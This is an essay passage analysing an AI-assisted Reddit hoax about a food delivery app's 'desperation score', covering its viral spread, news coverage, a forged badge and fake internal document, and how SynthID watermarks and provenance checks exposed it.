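Some readers had good reasons to doubt the post well before any reporter published a story about it. The poor English of the poster's replies and the library Wi-Fi were already suspicious, and programmers on another discussion site found more problems. One asked why someone who claimed not to care about being sued would use a burner laptop, and then reveal their resignation date, which could identify them. Another doubted that a company used to writing in euphemisms would call anything a "desperation score". The same commenter could believe some of the allegations individually, but not that one engineer had come across all of them.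 Someone else claimed to have worked with the poster and called them a compulsive liar, then admitted making this up to show how little an anonymous story proves.

Others on the same site defended the post. They argued that burnt-out people make careless mistakes, or that the details were too good to be invented. One saw no reason to doubt the claims and promised to stop using the apps. Even someone who read all the comments might have remained undecided, but would at least have known that people disputed the post.

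The screenshot showed the post without that argument. On Reddit, a suspicious reader could click on the username and see that the account was new, or scroll down and compare the spelling in the post with the spelling in the poster's replies. People who saw only the screenshot could do neither, so they could not notice the difference in the English, which was one of the best early clues.

Copies also outlast the original. The passage on the desperation score was still readable on Lemmy seven months later, in a comment by TheReturnOfPEB.

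People who doubted the screenshot could reply to it on X, but their replies were separate posts, so they didn't appear when someone shared the picture or a news site embedded it. DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu put his denial directly above the screenshot, so it had a better chance of reaching people. His post also showed the allegations to any of his followers who had missed them.

Copies of Reddit threads may soon become more important. Gach (2026) reported on 30 October, in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*, that Reddit is moving to a "logged-in only experience" because of AI. If people need an account to read a thread, those without one will have to depend on what others chose to copy.

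### Outrage and sharing

The X user who posted the screenshot added only three words of profanity. Research on social media gives some reason to expect a comment like that to help a post spread.

Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with a roughly 20% increase in sharing. The study was observational, so people may have used such words more often when they had something more shareable to say.

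The site's ranking can add to the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm showed about 800 users in early 2023 with those they would have seen in date order. Of the political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in date order. The users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

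*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), by McLoughlin and colleagues, is the closest research to the hoax. It combines data on more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets with two experiments on 1,475 people. Links from unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy sources. Outrage encouraged people to share misinformation at least as strongly as it encouraged them to share real news, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first.

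These studies mostly concern American politics, and none covers an anonymous confession about a company. They make it plausible that anger helped the screenshot spread, but they can't show how many of the 36.8 million impressions were due to anger. The post had other advantages, including a subject familiar to millions of customers and the puzzle of which company it meant.

### The news sites

The Verge was among the outlets that shared the post before anyone had checked it. Its journalist Andrew J. Hawkins linked to the post in a short item and asked readers which company they thought it was about. When Elissa Welle exposed the hoax for the same site, the words "viral Reddit confessional" in her article linked to Hawkins's item instead of the Reddit thread. Pixel Envy noticed that the item still included the question and had no update. Anyone who followed the link from Welle's article would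 have reached a page that presented the confession as real. The Verge corrected Welle's article on 5 January, but the correction concerned how the site had checked the badge.

The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *Developer for a major food app whistle blows on Reddit* (2026) also appeared on 5 January. The text used "alleged" and "supposedly" and later raised the question of whether any of the post was true, but the headline presented the poster as a real developer without qualification.

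A lifestyle article published the next day is the clearest case of uncritical coverage. Asbach (2026), in *Developer For Major Food Delivery App Says They Use A ‘Desperation Score’*, retold the main allegations at length, with only an early "if this is true" as a caveat. Newton's account had come out that morning, but the article doesn't mention the forged badge or document. It also reported that Reddit had quickly removed the post, though Engadget had found it still up after four days. Asbach quoted Xu's denial and took it as assurance that DoorDash was innocent, which left readers to conclude that another app was guilty.

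Pringle was more careful in Fortune, but the headline didn't mention a hoax. In mid-November 2026, the article still described the post's legitimacy as "up for debate", which was reasonable on 6 January but needed updating by November.

Xu's reply gave news sites a story they could report without checking the allegations, because a chief executive had strongly denied them whether or not the poster was lying. But reporters had to repeat the allegations to explain what Xu was denying. The Independent's *DoorDash CEO forced to respond to viral hoax claim that drivers’ pay* handled this better by putting "hoax" in the headline, although it too quoted the desperation-score passage.

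Even articles that exposed the hoax could mislead readers about its target. IBTimes UK's *DoorDash 'Deep Throat' Leak* reported that the post was fabricated, but a subheading said it made false claims about DoorDash, although the post never named a company. The article also said that AI had "boosted" the post as well as generated it, an allegation that doesn't appear in Platformer's or The Verge's account.

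A little reporting was enough to avoid most of these problems. Restaurant Business called the post "dubious" in its headline. It got the companies' responses and asked someone who knew the industry whether the priority-delivery claim made sense, steps that required neither access to the poster nor skill in detecting AI.

### AI-written posts and Reddit's rules

AI probably wrote the hoax post, and Reddit has many other AI-written posts. It is much harder to say how many, because text detectors make mistakes and Reddit's published figures don't measure AI writing. PPC Land reported that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, and that in early 2026 its automated systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day. But a person can write spam by hand, and an honest user can ask a chatbot to tidy up a true story.

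There is better evidence about why some people plant AI-generated posts on Reddit. Max Spero, whose company Pangram Labs makes an AI text detector, told TechCrunch after the hoax that businesses pay for "organic engagement" on Reddit, which in practice means AI-generated posts that mention their brand. Spero benefits if the problem looks serious, because he sells a product for finding such posts, but marketers describe much the same business. Chatbots often cite Reddit, so a brand mentioned in the right thread may end up in ChatGPT's recommendations. Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM offers this service, said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, according to *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Reddit had already taken some of those posts down, and she responded by continuing to publish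 new ones.

Ahmed also said that some clients had benefited from creating their own subreddits and moderating them. This is awkward for Reddit, which relies on moderators to catch such material. Community moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), citing 404 Media, reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, restricted posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy after finding that sellers had been systematically planting promotional material.

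The hoax doesn't fit this pattern well. It promoted no product and named no brand, and the poster spent two days messaging reporters, which a marketer would have little reason to do. It resembles the paid posts mainly in that it relied on Reddit's reputation as a place where ordinary people tell the truth about companies.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules on automated accounts on 25 March 2026, nearly three months after the hoax. Permitted bots now get an "[App]" label, which began appearing on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). If an account behaves like a bot, Reddit may ask for proof that a human is behind it, and may restrict the account if it doesn't get that proof. Huffman described these checks as rare and ruled out verifying everyone.

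Reddit prefers methods that don't reveal a user's name. One is a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor. This suggests that a human is present but doesn't show which human, or whether the same person runs other accounts. Reddit is also considering outside services that use biometrics to confirm that each user is a distinct person. It regards government ID as a last resort, for countries such as Britain and Australia where the law requires it.

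The rules don't ban AI-written text. Huffman called it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left each community to set its own policy. Reddit cares whether a person controls the account, whatever tools that person uses to write. In the same announcement, Huffman described conversation on Reddit as "always real (or at least, really creative writing)", as quoted by Social Media Today.

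These rules would probably not have stopped the hoax. Someone answered Newton's messages, misspelled words and haggled over what proof to send, and that person could also have touched a sensor. The check would have confirmed that the account had a human owner, but it would not have tested the poster's claim to be an engineer. Requiring a real name might have deterred the poster, but it would also deter genuine whistleblowers, who have more to lose.

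## The forged badge and internal document

Reddit never tested the poster's claim to be an engineer. When reporters did, the poster responded with a forged badge as proof of identity and the forged AllocNet-T document as evidence of the company's practices. Someone from the industry could quickly spot flaws in both, but reporters at several outlets spent part of a weekend on them, and the document fooled one reporter who has covered technology platforms for years.

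### An edited badge

An NBC News reporter sent the poster a photo of her staff badge, apparently to prove that she was a journalist and not someone from the company. The poster turned the photo into an image of an Uber Eats badge and offered it to other reporters as proof of employment.

She told Newton this on 6 January, after he had published a picture of the forgery. He had seen her original by the time he described it that day on TBPN, a live technology talk show. He guessed that the poster had given the photo to Google's Nano Banana and told it to make an Uber Eats version. The badge's watermark fits that guess, since it points to Google's tools.

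When Newton asked the poster for a way to verify their identity, the poster suggested a badge: "Would an employee tag with my name blurred off serve?" A reporter had just used a badge to vouch for herself, so the poster may have taken the idea from her along with the picture.

It is much easier to make a convincing fake badge by editing a real photo than by generating an image from a written description. Software that generates the whole image has to get everything right, including the proportions of the card, the reflections on the plastic, the shadow underneath and the slight blur of a phone picture taken too close. An edited photo keeps most of this from the original, so the software only has to change the logo, the lettering and perhaps the colours. One of TBPN's hosts had checked the badge for the usual signs of AI and found none, which he attributed to how much of the original photo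 Nano Banana leaves unchanged.

The hosts also recalled a recent case in which someone reportedly faked a DoorDash delivery with an AI-generated image of the customer's front door, perhaps based on a street-level photo. If so, a real picture again supplied the details the customer was most likely to check.

The blurring also helped the poster. A frightened employee would have hidden their name and face too, which are the parts of a badge that a reporter can look up. Without them, the picture showed only that someone had a card with a logo on it.

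But because the poster had edited a real photo instead of inventing a badge, the forgery could be checked against an original. That photo belonged to a journalist working on the same story, who could compare the two once Newton published the forgery. The poster had also copied the design of an NBC badge, so anyone with a real Uber badge could have noticed that it was wrong.

The clearest mistake was the brand. Former Uber employees told Newton that there are no separate Uber Eats badges. This mistake would have exposed even a flawless picture as fake. A reporter can also check it easily by asking a former employee, without alerting the company or endangering the source. A more careful forger would have copied a photo of a genuine Uber badge.

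Even a genuine badge would have proved fairly little. It might have been stolen, borrowed or years out of date. At best it would have shown that the poster worked for Uber, and many Uber employees don't know how its software sets drivers' pay.

### Eighteen pages on AllocNet-T

The document's full title was "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". The jargon is plausible because it describes a model that a delivery company would want. "Supply" can mean the drivers available for work, "temporal" means that the model follows them over time, and "high-dimensional" means that it uses many variables.

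The supposed author was Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division". The document was dated 14 October 2024, almost 15 months before the post, and had the word "Confidential" on every page. A forger could easily type all of these details.

Most of the document uses formulas, charts and diagrams to describe the design of an AI system that supposedly produces the desperation score. According to Platformer, by the end it also supports every other allegation in the post, including those with no obvious connection to the score. One passage describes "automated 'Greyballing' protocols for regulatory evasion", borrowing the name of Uber's old tool for hiding from officials. Newton couldn't see why a technical paper on software would have a long section on regulatory affairs.

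The document's breadth is one of the best reasons to think it is a forgery. It covers the same subjects as the Reddit post: delivery speeds, fees, tips, drivers' pay and lobbying. In a large company, different teams would normally handle these. Engineers writing about a model of driver behaviour in 2024 would have had no reason to cover them all, and could not have known which ones a Reddit post would mention in 2026. Someone writing it to back up the post would have covered exactly those subjects.

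The document also added less support than it seemed to, because the same anonymous person supplied both the document and the accusation. Their agreement showed only that this person was consistent, since sources must be independent to corroborate each other.

TBPN Digest reports that Newton now believes AI generated the document to order. He doesn't quite say this in the interview, but he does say that the poster disappeared after he asked for more evidence and came back with the file. He describes the gap as a full day, though in his written account it lasted from Saturday until Sunday morning. Either was ample time to generate 18 pages with AI.

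In the last pages, the company is exploring whether data from drivers' Apple Watches could identify those in distress, who might accept worse pay. The pages also include a proposal to listen through drivers' phones to "detect ambient vehicle noise (crying, arguments)" and adjust pay offers to the driver's mood.

These schemes would be hard to keep secret. An app needs the owner's permission to use an iPhone's microphone or read health data, and a coloured dot appears on the screen while the microphone is on. Thousands of drivers would have seen that dot if a delivery app had been listening to them between orders. The wording is also odd because it treats crying as a vehicle noise.

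### Why it worked on Newton

Newton had read many papers about AI and, by his own account, perhaps half understood them. The AllocNet-T document looked like those papers. A reader who usually can't follow the formulas in a genuine paper can't tell that the formulas in a fake one are meaningless.

Newton also wanted it to be true. He was about to return from holiday and needed something to write about, and the allegations were the kind of story Platformer exists to cover. The increasingly outrageous claims might have made him suspicious, but in what he calls his "state of wishful thinking" the document looked like a smoking gun. He told TBPN that AI is "a superpower for motivated reasoning", because it can immediately produce material to support whatever someone already wants to believe.

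The former ridesharing engineer who read the document for Newton had objected that companies keep such papers narrow and don't put sinister plans in writing.

The second objection is too strong. Amazon employees wrote about a "reputation tinderbox" in emails that the FTC later quoted. In 2022, a source gave The Guardian more than 124,000 of Uber's emails, invoices and other documents, known as the Uber Files. A Washington Post news alert, recalled by the Columbia Journalism Review, reported one finding, that Uber had used violent clashes between its drivers and taxi workers to put pressure on politicians. A reporter who assumed that companies never write such things down would have dismissed this genuine leak.

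The Uber Files support the engineer's first objection. Sorting through them took the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and 43 news outlets in 29 countries. The emails and invoices were routine work records, and reporters had to piece together what they showed. The AllocNet-T document put every accusation in one file, in an order a reporter could follow, and left little to find out.

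### The conversations on Signal

Newton now sees the poster's reply within nine minutes as the first warning sign. The post had around 80,000 upvotes by then, and he had assumed he would never hear back. But a fast reply is weak evidence of a hoax, because someone who has just accused a large company of fraud, honestly or not, may well be watching their messages. A forger who had read Newton's article could also wait until the evening to reply.

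The poster then answered mostly in one or two words, which was odd for someone who had written such a wordy post. The messages were also full of spelling mistakes, unlike the post. But Newton has dealt with many anonymous sources, and he told TBPN that they are often skittish at first because they have no reason to trust him. He kept the poster talking so he could judge the evidence as a whole.

That approach worked for an unexpected reason. Each time Newton asked for more, the poster sent him something he could test. If the poster had refused, Newton would have had an unproven story and no forgery to expose.

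On Sunday the poster also pressured Newton by saying that other reporters had the document. That was probably true, because Shultz had received a copy too. Genuine sources also approach several reporters, and some are impatient. But sharing the file widely didn't fit very well with the poster's claim to be terrified of getting caught, because every extra copy of a confidential file gives a company another chance to trace the leak.

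Newton's request for current or former colleagues was a much better test. The answer, "Not really", proves little by itself, because a real engineer afraid of exposure might also have given it. But a forger can't easily say yes, because they would have to supply a second person who also appears to have worked at Uber and can discuss the system without contradicting the document. A determined forger could play that part from another account, so it is safest for the reporter to find a colleague without the source's help. Newton did something close to this by taking the document to an engineer he already knew.

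By then he was suspicious enough to check the badge for a watermark, and after seeing the result he demanded a name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster left at once. Again, a frightened employee might refuse, though most would probably argue first or suggest some other form of proof, as the poster had done on Saturday. A better forger could have had a profile ready, with a career history that AI can write in seconds. But a reporter can still ask how old the profile is, whether people at the company are connected to it, and whether any of them remember working with its owner.

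The Verge described receiving the badge, which it could check for a watermark without further help from the poster. Shultz had a document to assess, so he had to question the person who sent it. Questioning the sender warns a forger in a way that checking the badge does not, but the sender's reaction is also evidence.

All three reporters found that the poster had left Signal, but this may have been a single deletion. Signal ties an account to a phone number, and if the poster used the same account with all three, deleting it would have ended every conversation at once. Newton places the deletion a few hours after he asked for a name, and Shultz places it soon after he began to press the poster. Either reporter may have prompted it, or the poster may simply have tired of the conversations.

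Jones credits AI detectors and communication with Uber for exposing the hoax. Both mattered, but Jones leaves out the questions that first made Newton suspicious. This omission affects Jones's forecast that checking documents will become much more difficult for reporters, lawyers, bankers and the police, and that AI companies will probably have to solve the problem. Better fakes would be very bad news if only software could catch them, but asking a source for a colleague who can confirm the story works equally well however realistic the picture is.

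### Effort as a sign of authenticity

Newton argues that a long technical document is no longer a sign that a source is genuine, because AI has removed the effort of writing such documents.

A rule from probability theory, Bayes' theorem, makes the argument easier to examine:

odds after seeing the document = odds before × (chance that a genuine source would send it ÷ chance that a hoaxer would send it)

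Suppose that one in five anonymous tipsters with a story like this is genuine, so the odds that a tipster is genuine start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that 30% of genuine tipsters could supply a long technical document, but only 1% of hoaxers would make the effort to forge one. Receiving the document multiplies the odds by 30. They become 30 to 4, so the reporter can be about 88% confident that the source is genuine.

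If AI raises the share of hoaxers who send such a document to 30%, the same as for real employees, the reporter's confidence in the source stays at 20%. If the hoaxers' share rises to 60%, confidence drops to about 11%. The document then counts against the source, because hoaxers can produce one more easily than employees, who risk their jobs by copying files. These percentages are invented, but they show that a reporter can learn nothing from the existence of an impressive document, or even grow more suspicious, without finding a mistake in it.

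I think the argument is right about length and polish but overstates how much protection they used to give. The effort required deterred pranksters and people with mild grudges, but not anyone with a strong motive and a budget, such as an intelligence service. AI has mainly increased the number of people who can make a convincing document, including some who would once have given up partway through.

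Some kinds of effort are also still hard to fake. If a forger used AI to generate thousands of internal emails instead of one report, reporters could check the dates, meetings and names in them against travel records, court filings and the memories of people who were there. The AllocNet-T document was mostly formulas and plans, so it contained very few specific events to check.

### The cost of checking

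Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, told Platformer that large language models are "weapons of mass fabrication". He worries less that reporters will publish the fakes than that they will waste time on them. Fabricators can now send evidence plausible enough to need checking, in quantities that weren't possible before, and checking it takes time away from real leads. Axios adds that newsrooms are shrinking, which leaves fewer people to do this work.

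The poster could make the files quickly and send them to any number of people, but each newsroom had to check what it received for itself. At least five outlets dealt with the poster. If each spent only four hours checking, that would be 20 hours of work in response to perhaps one hour of forging. A sixth outlet would have added four more hours of checking but almost no work for the poster.

A reporter can reject a document without proving that it is fake, because the burden of proof is on the source. Newton writes that no good reporter would have run a story based on a single document and an unknown source. A reporter who applies this rule can ask for the source's name at the start, get a refusal and move on within minutes. Newton spent longer because the story would have been big if true. He was disappointed when it collapsed, until his boyfriend suggested that readers might be more interested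 in how it had collapsed.

The quick rule also hurts genuine whistleblowers, some of whom won't give their name to a stranger on the first day. Newton's patient approach is meant for them. If reporters receive ten fakes for every real leak, they will have less patience and will turn away some people with true stories.

AI also makes some checking easier. Newton needed only one upload and one question to search for a watermark. He told TBPN that he regularly has ChatGPT fact-check his drafts, and that it catches his mistakes, which it had not done well a year earlier. A reporter who can't follow a page of formulas can now ask a chatbot what each symbol means and whether the equations make sense together. The answer may be wrong, but it can still give the reporter pointed questions to ask the source.

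None of the reporters known to have received the forged papers published them as genuine. Newton posted the entire AllocNet-T document online, but as an example of what people now send to journalists. Shultz, quoted by Pixel Envy, believes the poster was hoping that someone would publish "a libelous 'scoop'".

The press did well here, but this is only one case, and the forger was careless. Reporters also check allegations like these thoroughly, because falsely accusing a company like Uber of fraud risks a lawsuit. And lists of failed hoaxes leave out any forgery that was never detected.

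### Earlier fakes

Newton says he has been alert to forged leaks since 2004, when Dan Rather presented a CBS report on President George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard. The report relied on memos supposedly written in the early 1970s. Critics soon pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor. Within two weeks, CBS said it could not prove the memos were authentic and should not have used them. Its source admitted misleading the network about where he got them.

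Those memos were a few short pages that took very little labour and no AI to make, yet they got past CBS, a large news organisation with lawyers and document examiners. CBS knew who its source was but had no reliable account of where the papers had been for 30 years. Asking where a document has been is as useful for a file from an image generator as for a photocopy.

The 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, a far bigger operation, mixed phony emails with authentic ones so that anyone who confirmed some of them would be more inclined to trust the others. Newton attributes the leak to Russian military intelligence, which released the material two days before the final vote. The poster's badge worked the same way, with a real photograph making a false logo look believable. The poster did not need a break-in to get authentic material, as the Russian operation did, because a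 reporter had sent a real badge.

Mantzarlis compares the hoax with Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends fabricated material to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to verify it, partly to waste their time. He is comparing their effects, since he guesses that the poster was playing a prank.

AI-made sources did appear in published articles in 2025. That May, Wired ran a feature under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who held their weddings inside video games. It quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could later trace. The trade publication Press Gazette reported in August that Wired, Business Insider and several other outlets had removed articles by Blanchard, who seems not to have existed.

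Wired's editors explained afterwards that the feature had not gone through the full fact-check that a new contributor's work should get. They became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details the magazine's payment system needed. They ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human.

Blanchard sent no badge or confidential papers, and got into print because an editor didn't ask who the writer was until it was time to pay. The story was charming and accused nobody, so no company had a reason to complain. The delivery hoax made allegations so serious that reporters wanted to know who was making them, and the poster had no answer.

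## What the watermark in the badge showed

Newton and The Verge both tested the badge with Gemini. Newton quotes Gemini's answer in Platformer that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI". The Verge's reporter got the same sentence with a few extra words attributing the finding to "a digital watermark analysis".

Google announced the watermark, called SynthID, in August 2023, but Gemini could not check for it until November 2025, less than two months before the hoax. Before then, a reporter would have needed access to a separate detector that Google was testing with journalists and others.

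The two checks weren't fully independent. The poster apparently sent both outlets the same picture, and the same software examined it each time, so an error in the software would probably have produced the same wrong answer twice.

### The Verge's correction

The first version of The Verge's article cited Gemini's written comments about the content of the badge picture as evidence that AI had generated it. Those comments are a much worse reason for rejecting the badge than a watermark is. On 5 January, The Verge kept its conclusion but corrected the article to explain that it had used Gemini to search for a SynthID watermark and had found one.

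A chatbot's comments about a picture are an opinion. The chatbot processes the picture along with the question and writes a plausible reply, perhaps mentioning odd lettering or lighting that looks too even. It doesn't remember pictures it made for other users, and it can mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one or the reverse. Newton notes in Platformer that AI systems are notoriously unreliable at identifying their own output.

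A watermark search uses separate software to check the pixels for a pattern that Google's tools add on purpose. It can work just as well on a picture like the badge, where a TBPN host had spotted no signs of AI.

The two kinds of answer are easy to confuse because both appear in the same chat window, in the same confident prose. A reply that mentions SynthID or a watermark analysis is probably reporting a search, while a reply about fonts and shadows is only an opinion. The sentence Newton quoted mentions neither, but it is almost identical to the one The Verge received.

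### Hiding a pattern in the pixels

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes the system at length. It consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, leaving it almost identical to the original. The decoder looks for changes of that kind in any image it is given.

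The encoder works on finished images, so it can mark the output of any generator, and Google can use one system for all its image tools. Other methods add the mark while generating the picture, which can avoid any loss of quality. But each of those methods depends on a particular generator, so Google might need another detector for each new model.

The networks learn through repeated practice:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
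2. Software edits both the marked picture and an unmarked one, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating them.
3. The decoder classifies each edited picture as marked or unmarked.
4. The training process adjusts both networks to reduce the number of mistakes.

In the paper's notation, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

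Here, x is an image, τ is a randomly chosen edit, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes failing to detect the watermark in an edited image, and the second penalizes finding one in an edited image that never had it. The condition at the end keeps d, the visible difference between the original and marked images, below a small limit, ε.

Loosening that limit would allow a stronger pattern that survived rougher treatment, but people would start to notice it. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement to decide what was invisible. During development, they compared original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked ones. They aimed for a system that kept their success rate close to 50%, the same as guessing. Logos in a few flat colours were among the difficult cases because they have little detail in which to hide a pattern. The logo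 on the badge, however, was part of a photograph, with reflections and shadows around it.

The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload. The version Google offers to partner companies can fit 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture, which is enough to identify the generator that made it or the company using the system.

### From a score to a verdict

The decoder outputs a score, which is higher when the pattern seems to be present. Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the check reports a watermark.

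Suppose unmarked pictures nearly always score below 3, and a marked picture scores 9 when it is new and 4 after heavy editing. With a threshold of 5, the check misses the edited copy. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches it but also flags the occasional unmarked picture that scores 3.6. If the scores of marked and unmarked pictures overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

Gowal and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false positives. It starts with a large collection of pictures known to have no watermark, and measures how unusual a new picture's score would be among them:

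p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

If the collection contains 9,999 pictures and only four of them score as high as the badge, p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A check that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.1% or less would report one here. On average, it would wrongly flag no more than one unmarked picture in a thousand, provided the collection resembles the pictures people upload. If 19 pictures had scored as high as the badge, p would be 0.2%, and the check would report nothing. A check that also compares the score with a collection of marked pictures can withhold a verdict in unclear cases.

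The researchers tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs. They calibrated it to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, put the marked photographs through 30 common edits, and counted how often the decoder still found the mark. The closest competitor overall was WAM, a watermarking model from Meta. In the table, "typical" means the researchers chose each edit's strength at random, and "severe" means they used the most extreme setting.

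| Edit | SynthID, typical | SynthID, severe | WAM, typical | WAM, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as cropping or rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

Even after severe combinations of edits, SynthID missed only about one marked picture in 50. These results don't include a separate figure for screenshots. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that the mark is meant to survive them. A screenshot often resizes and recompresses a picture, so good results on those edits are encouraging but not a direct test.

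Google's researchers produced these figures using ordinary edits and a version of SynthID that may perform differently from the one in Gemini. If Gemini's error rates are similar, its check finds about 99.98% of marked pictures and flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result then multiplies the odds of a watermark by about 1,000. If Newton had thought there was only a 1% chance that the badge carried one, the result should have raised that to about 91%. If he had started at 20%, which seems low given how suspicious he was by then, it should have raised that to 99.6%.

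At the same error rate, a large website that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a million of them.

### What the positive result supports

The result is very good evidence that one of Google's AI tools generated or edited the picture. It is weaker evidence of how much of the picture was fake, despite the words "most or all".

The encoder watermarks the whole image a tool outputs, including any parts the tool hardly changed. The check attributed most or all of the badge image to Google AI, but much of it may have come straight from the NBC reporter's photo. The phrase "edited or generated" covers anything from a small retouch to a complete invention.

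Gemini's result alone did not prove that the badge was forged, because a real employee could have photographed a real badge, used one of Google's AI tools to blur the name, and sent a picture with the same watermark. The Uber Eats branding and the NBC reporter's original photo ruled out that explanation. A reporter who rejected every picture with a watermark would turn away some honest sources who had used AI to hide their names.

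The result didn't identify the forger either. A 136-bit payload has ample room for an account number, and Gowal and colleagues mention that a payload can help tell users apart, but the replies that Newton and The Verge quoted named only "Google AI". Checking a photograph also couldn't show whether a delivery company rates its drivers' desperation.

Someone can also add a false watermark to a genuine picture. A company could then use the mark to dismiss a real whistleblower's photo as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues treat this as a serious threat. One defence they discuss is to require a second match, against a database of images that Google's tools have produced. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone added a false mark to the badge.

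### When the check finds nothing

If the poster had used another company's image generator, Gemini would probably have found no SynthID watermark, even though the badge would still have been fake. An image from ChatGPT, for example, would have passed the check in January 2026, because OpenAI did not begin adding SynthID to its images until May. It announced the change in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

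A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a reporter thinks a picture is equally likely to be AI-made or real, and that half of all AI-made pictures carry a mark the check can find. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls from 50% to about 33%, which is still far too high for the reporter to vouch for the source.

Heavy compression or editing can also make a SynthID watermark hard to detect, according to the broadcasters' association EBU (2026), which reports seeing the detector miss a copy of one Google-made image. People have also released tools that they claim can remove the watermarks. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive.

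OpenAI's own checker sensibly reports no conclusion when it finds no sign that an image came from OpenAI. The reporters were lucky that the poster used a Google tool, because this gave them a clear positive result.

### Signed records

A watermark can survive a lot of handling, but the public can usually learn little from it beyond which company's tools were involved. A signed provenance record can give a fuller history of a picture. It is part of the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the image.

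The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, and the records are called Content Credentials. They can show which software made a picture, when it was made, and how someone edited it later. The software signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can verify the signature, and the verification fails if someone has altered the signed information.

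OpenAI's *Content provenance* includes a sample result for programmers. The image's C2PA record lists OpenAI as the issuer, the model, and the time of creation to the second, but the SynthID search finds nothing. The two checks are separate, so an image can pass one and fail the other.

According to OpenAI, ordinary handling such as uploading, downloading, resizing or taking a screenshot can strip or break these records. Watermarks tend to last longer, so OpenAI now uses both. A watermark can also contain a unique identifier, and heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains that software could potentially use it to restore a missing record.

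Neither Newton nor The Verge mentioned a signed record in the badge image. If one had survived, it might have shown when the poster made the picture and perhaps that it began as a different photograph. But even a perfect record describes only the file, so if the poster had sent an unedited photo of a stolen badge, a valid signature would not have revealed the theft.

### Checkers in late 2026

Checking a picture has become easier since the hoax. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its standalone SynthID Detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People can use it without asking a chatbot, so they don't risk mistaking a chatbot's opinion for a watermark search.

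According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector also works on content from Google's partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean technology company Kakao, with Apple to follow soon. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, also announced in May that it would adopt SynthID, heise online reported.

Several other companies released checkers in 2026, and EBU compared them:

| Checker | What it looks for | Files | Main limit |
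|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Images, video, audio | Covers only Google and its partners |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA records | Images, audio | Covers only OpenAI's tools |
| Meta | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio | Covers only Meta's tools |
| TikTok | Invisible watermarks and C2PA records | Images, video | Covers only tools from its parent company, ByteDance |
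| Nvidia | Statistical traces of AI generation | Video | Public can use only a demo |

A July Reuters analysis cited by EBU found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, a very common edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. SynthID did far better on such edits in Google's tests, but Google was testing its own tool, while Reuters tested Meta's from outside.

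A reporter who received a suspicious badge today might have to try several of these sites, and could still get no answer if the forger had used a generator that none of them covers. Nvidia's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a watermark, but it works only on video and only estimates how likely a clip is to be synthetic. The EBU had mixed results with the demo.

Social media sites could run such checks automatically and label what they find. Around the time Google added the SynthID search to Gemini, Indicator reported that its audit had found platforms far behind on their promises to label AI content. Better labelling would not have helped with the badge, because the poster sent it to reporters privately on Signal, and they had to decide for themselves to check it.

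### Marking laws

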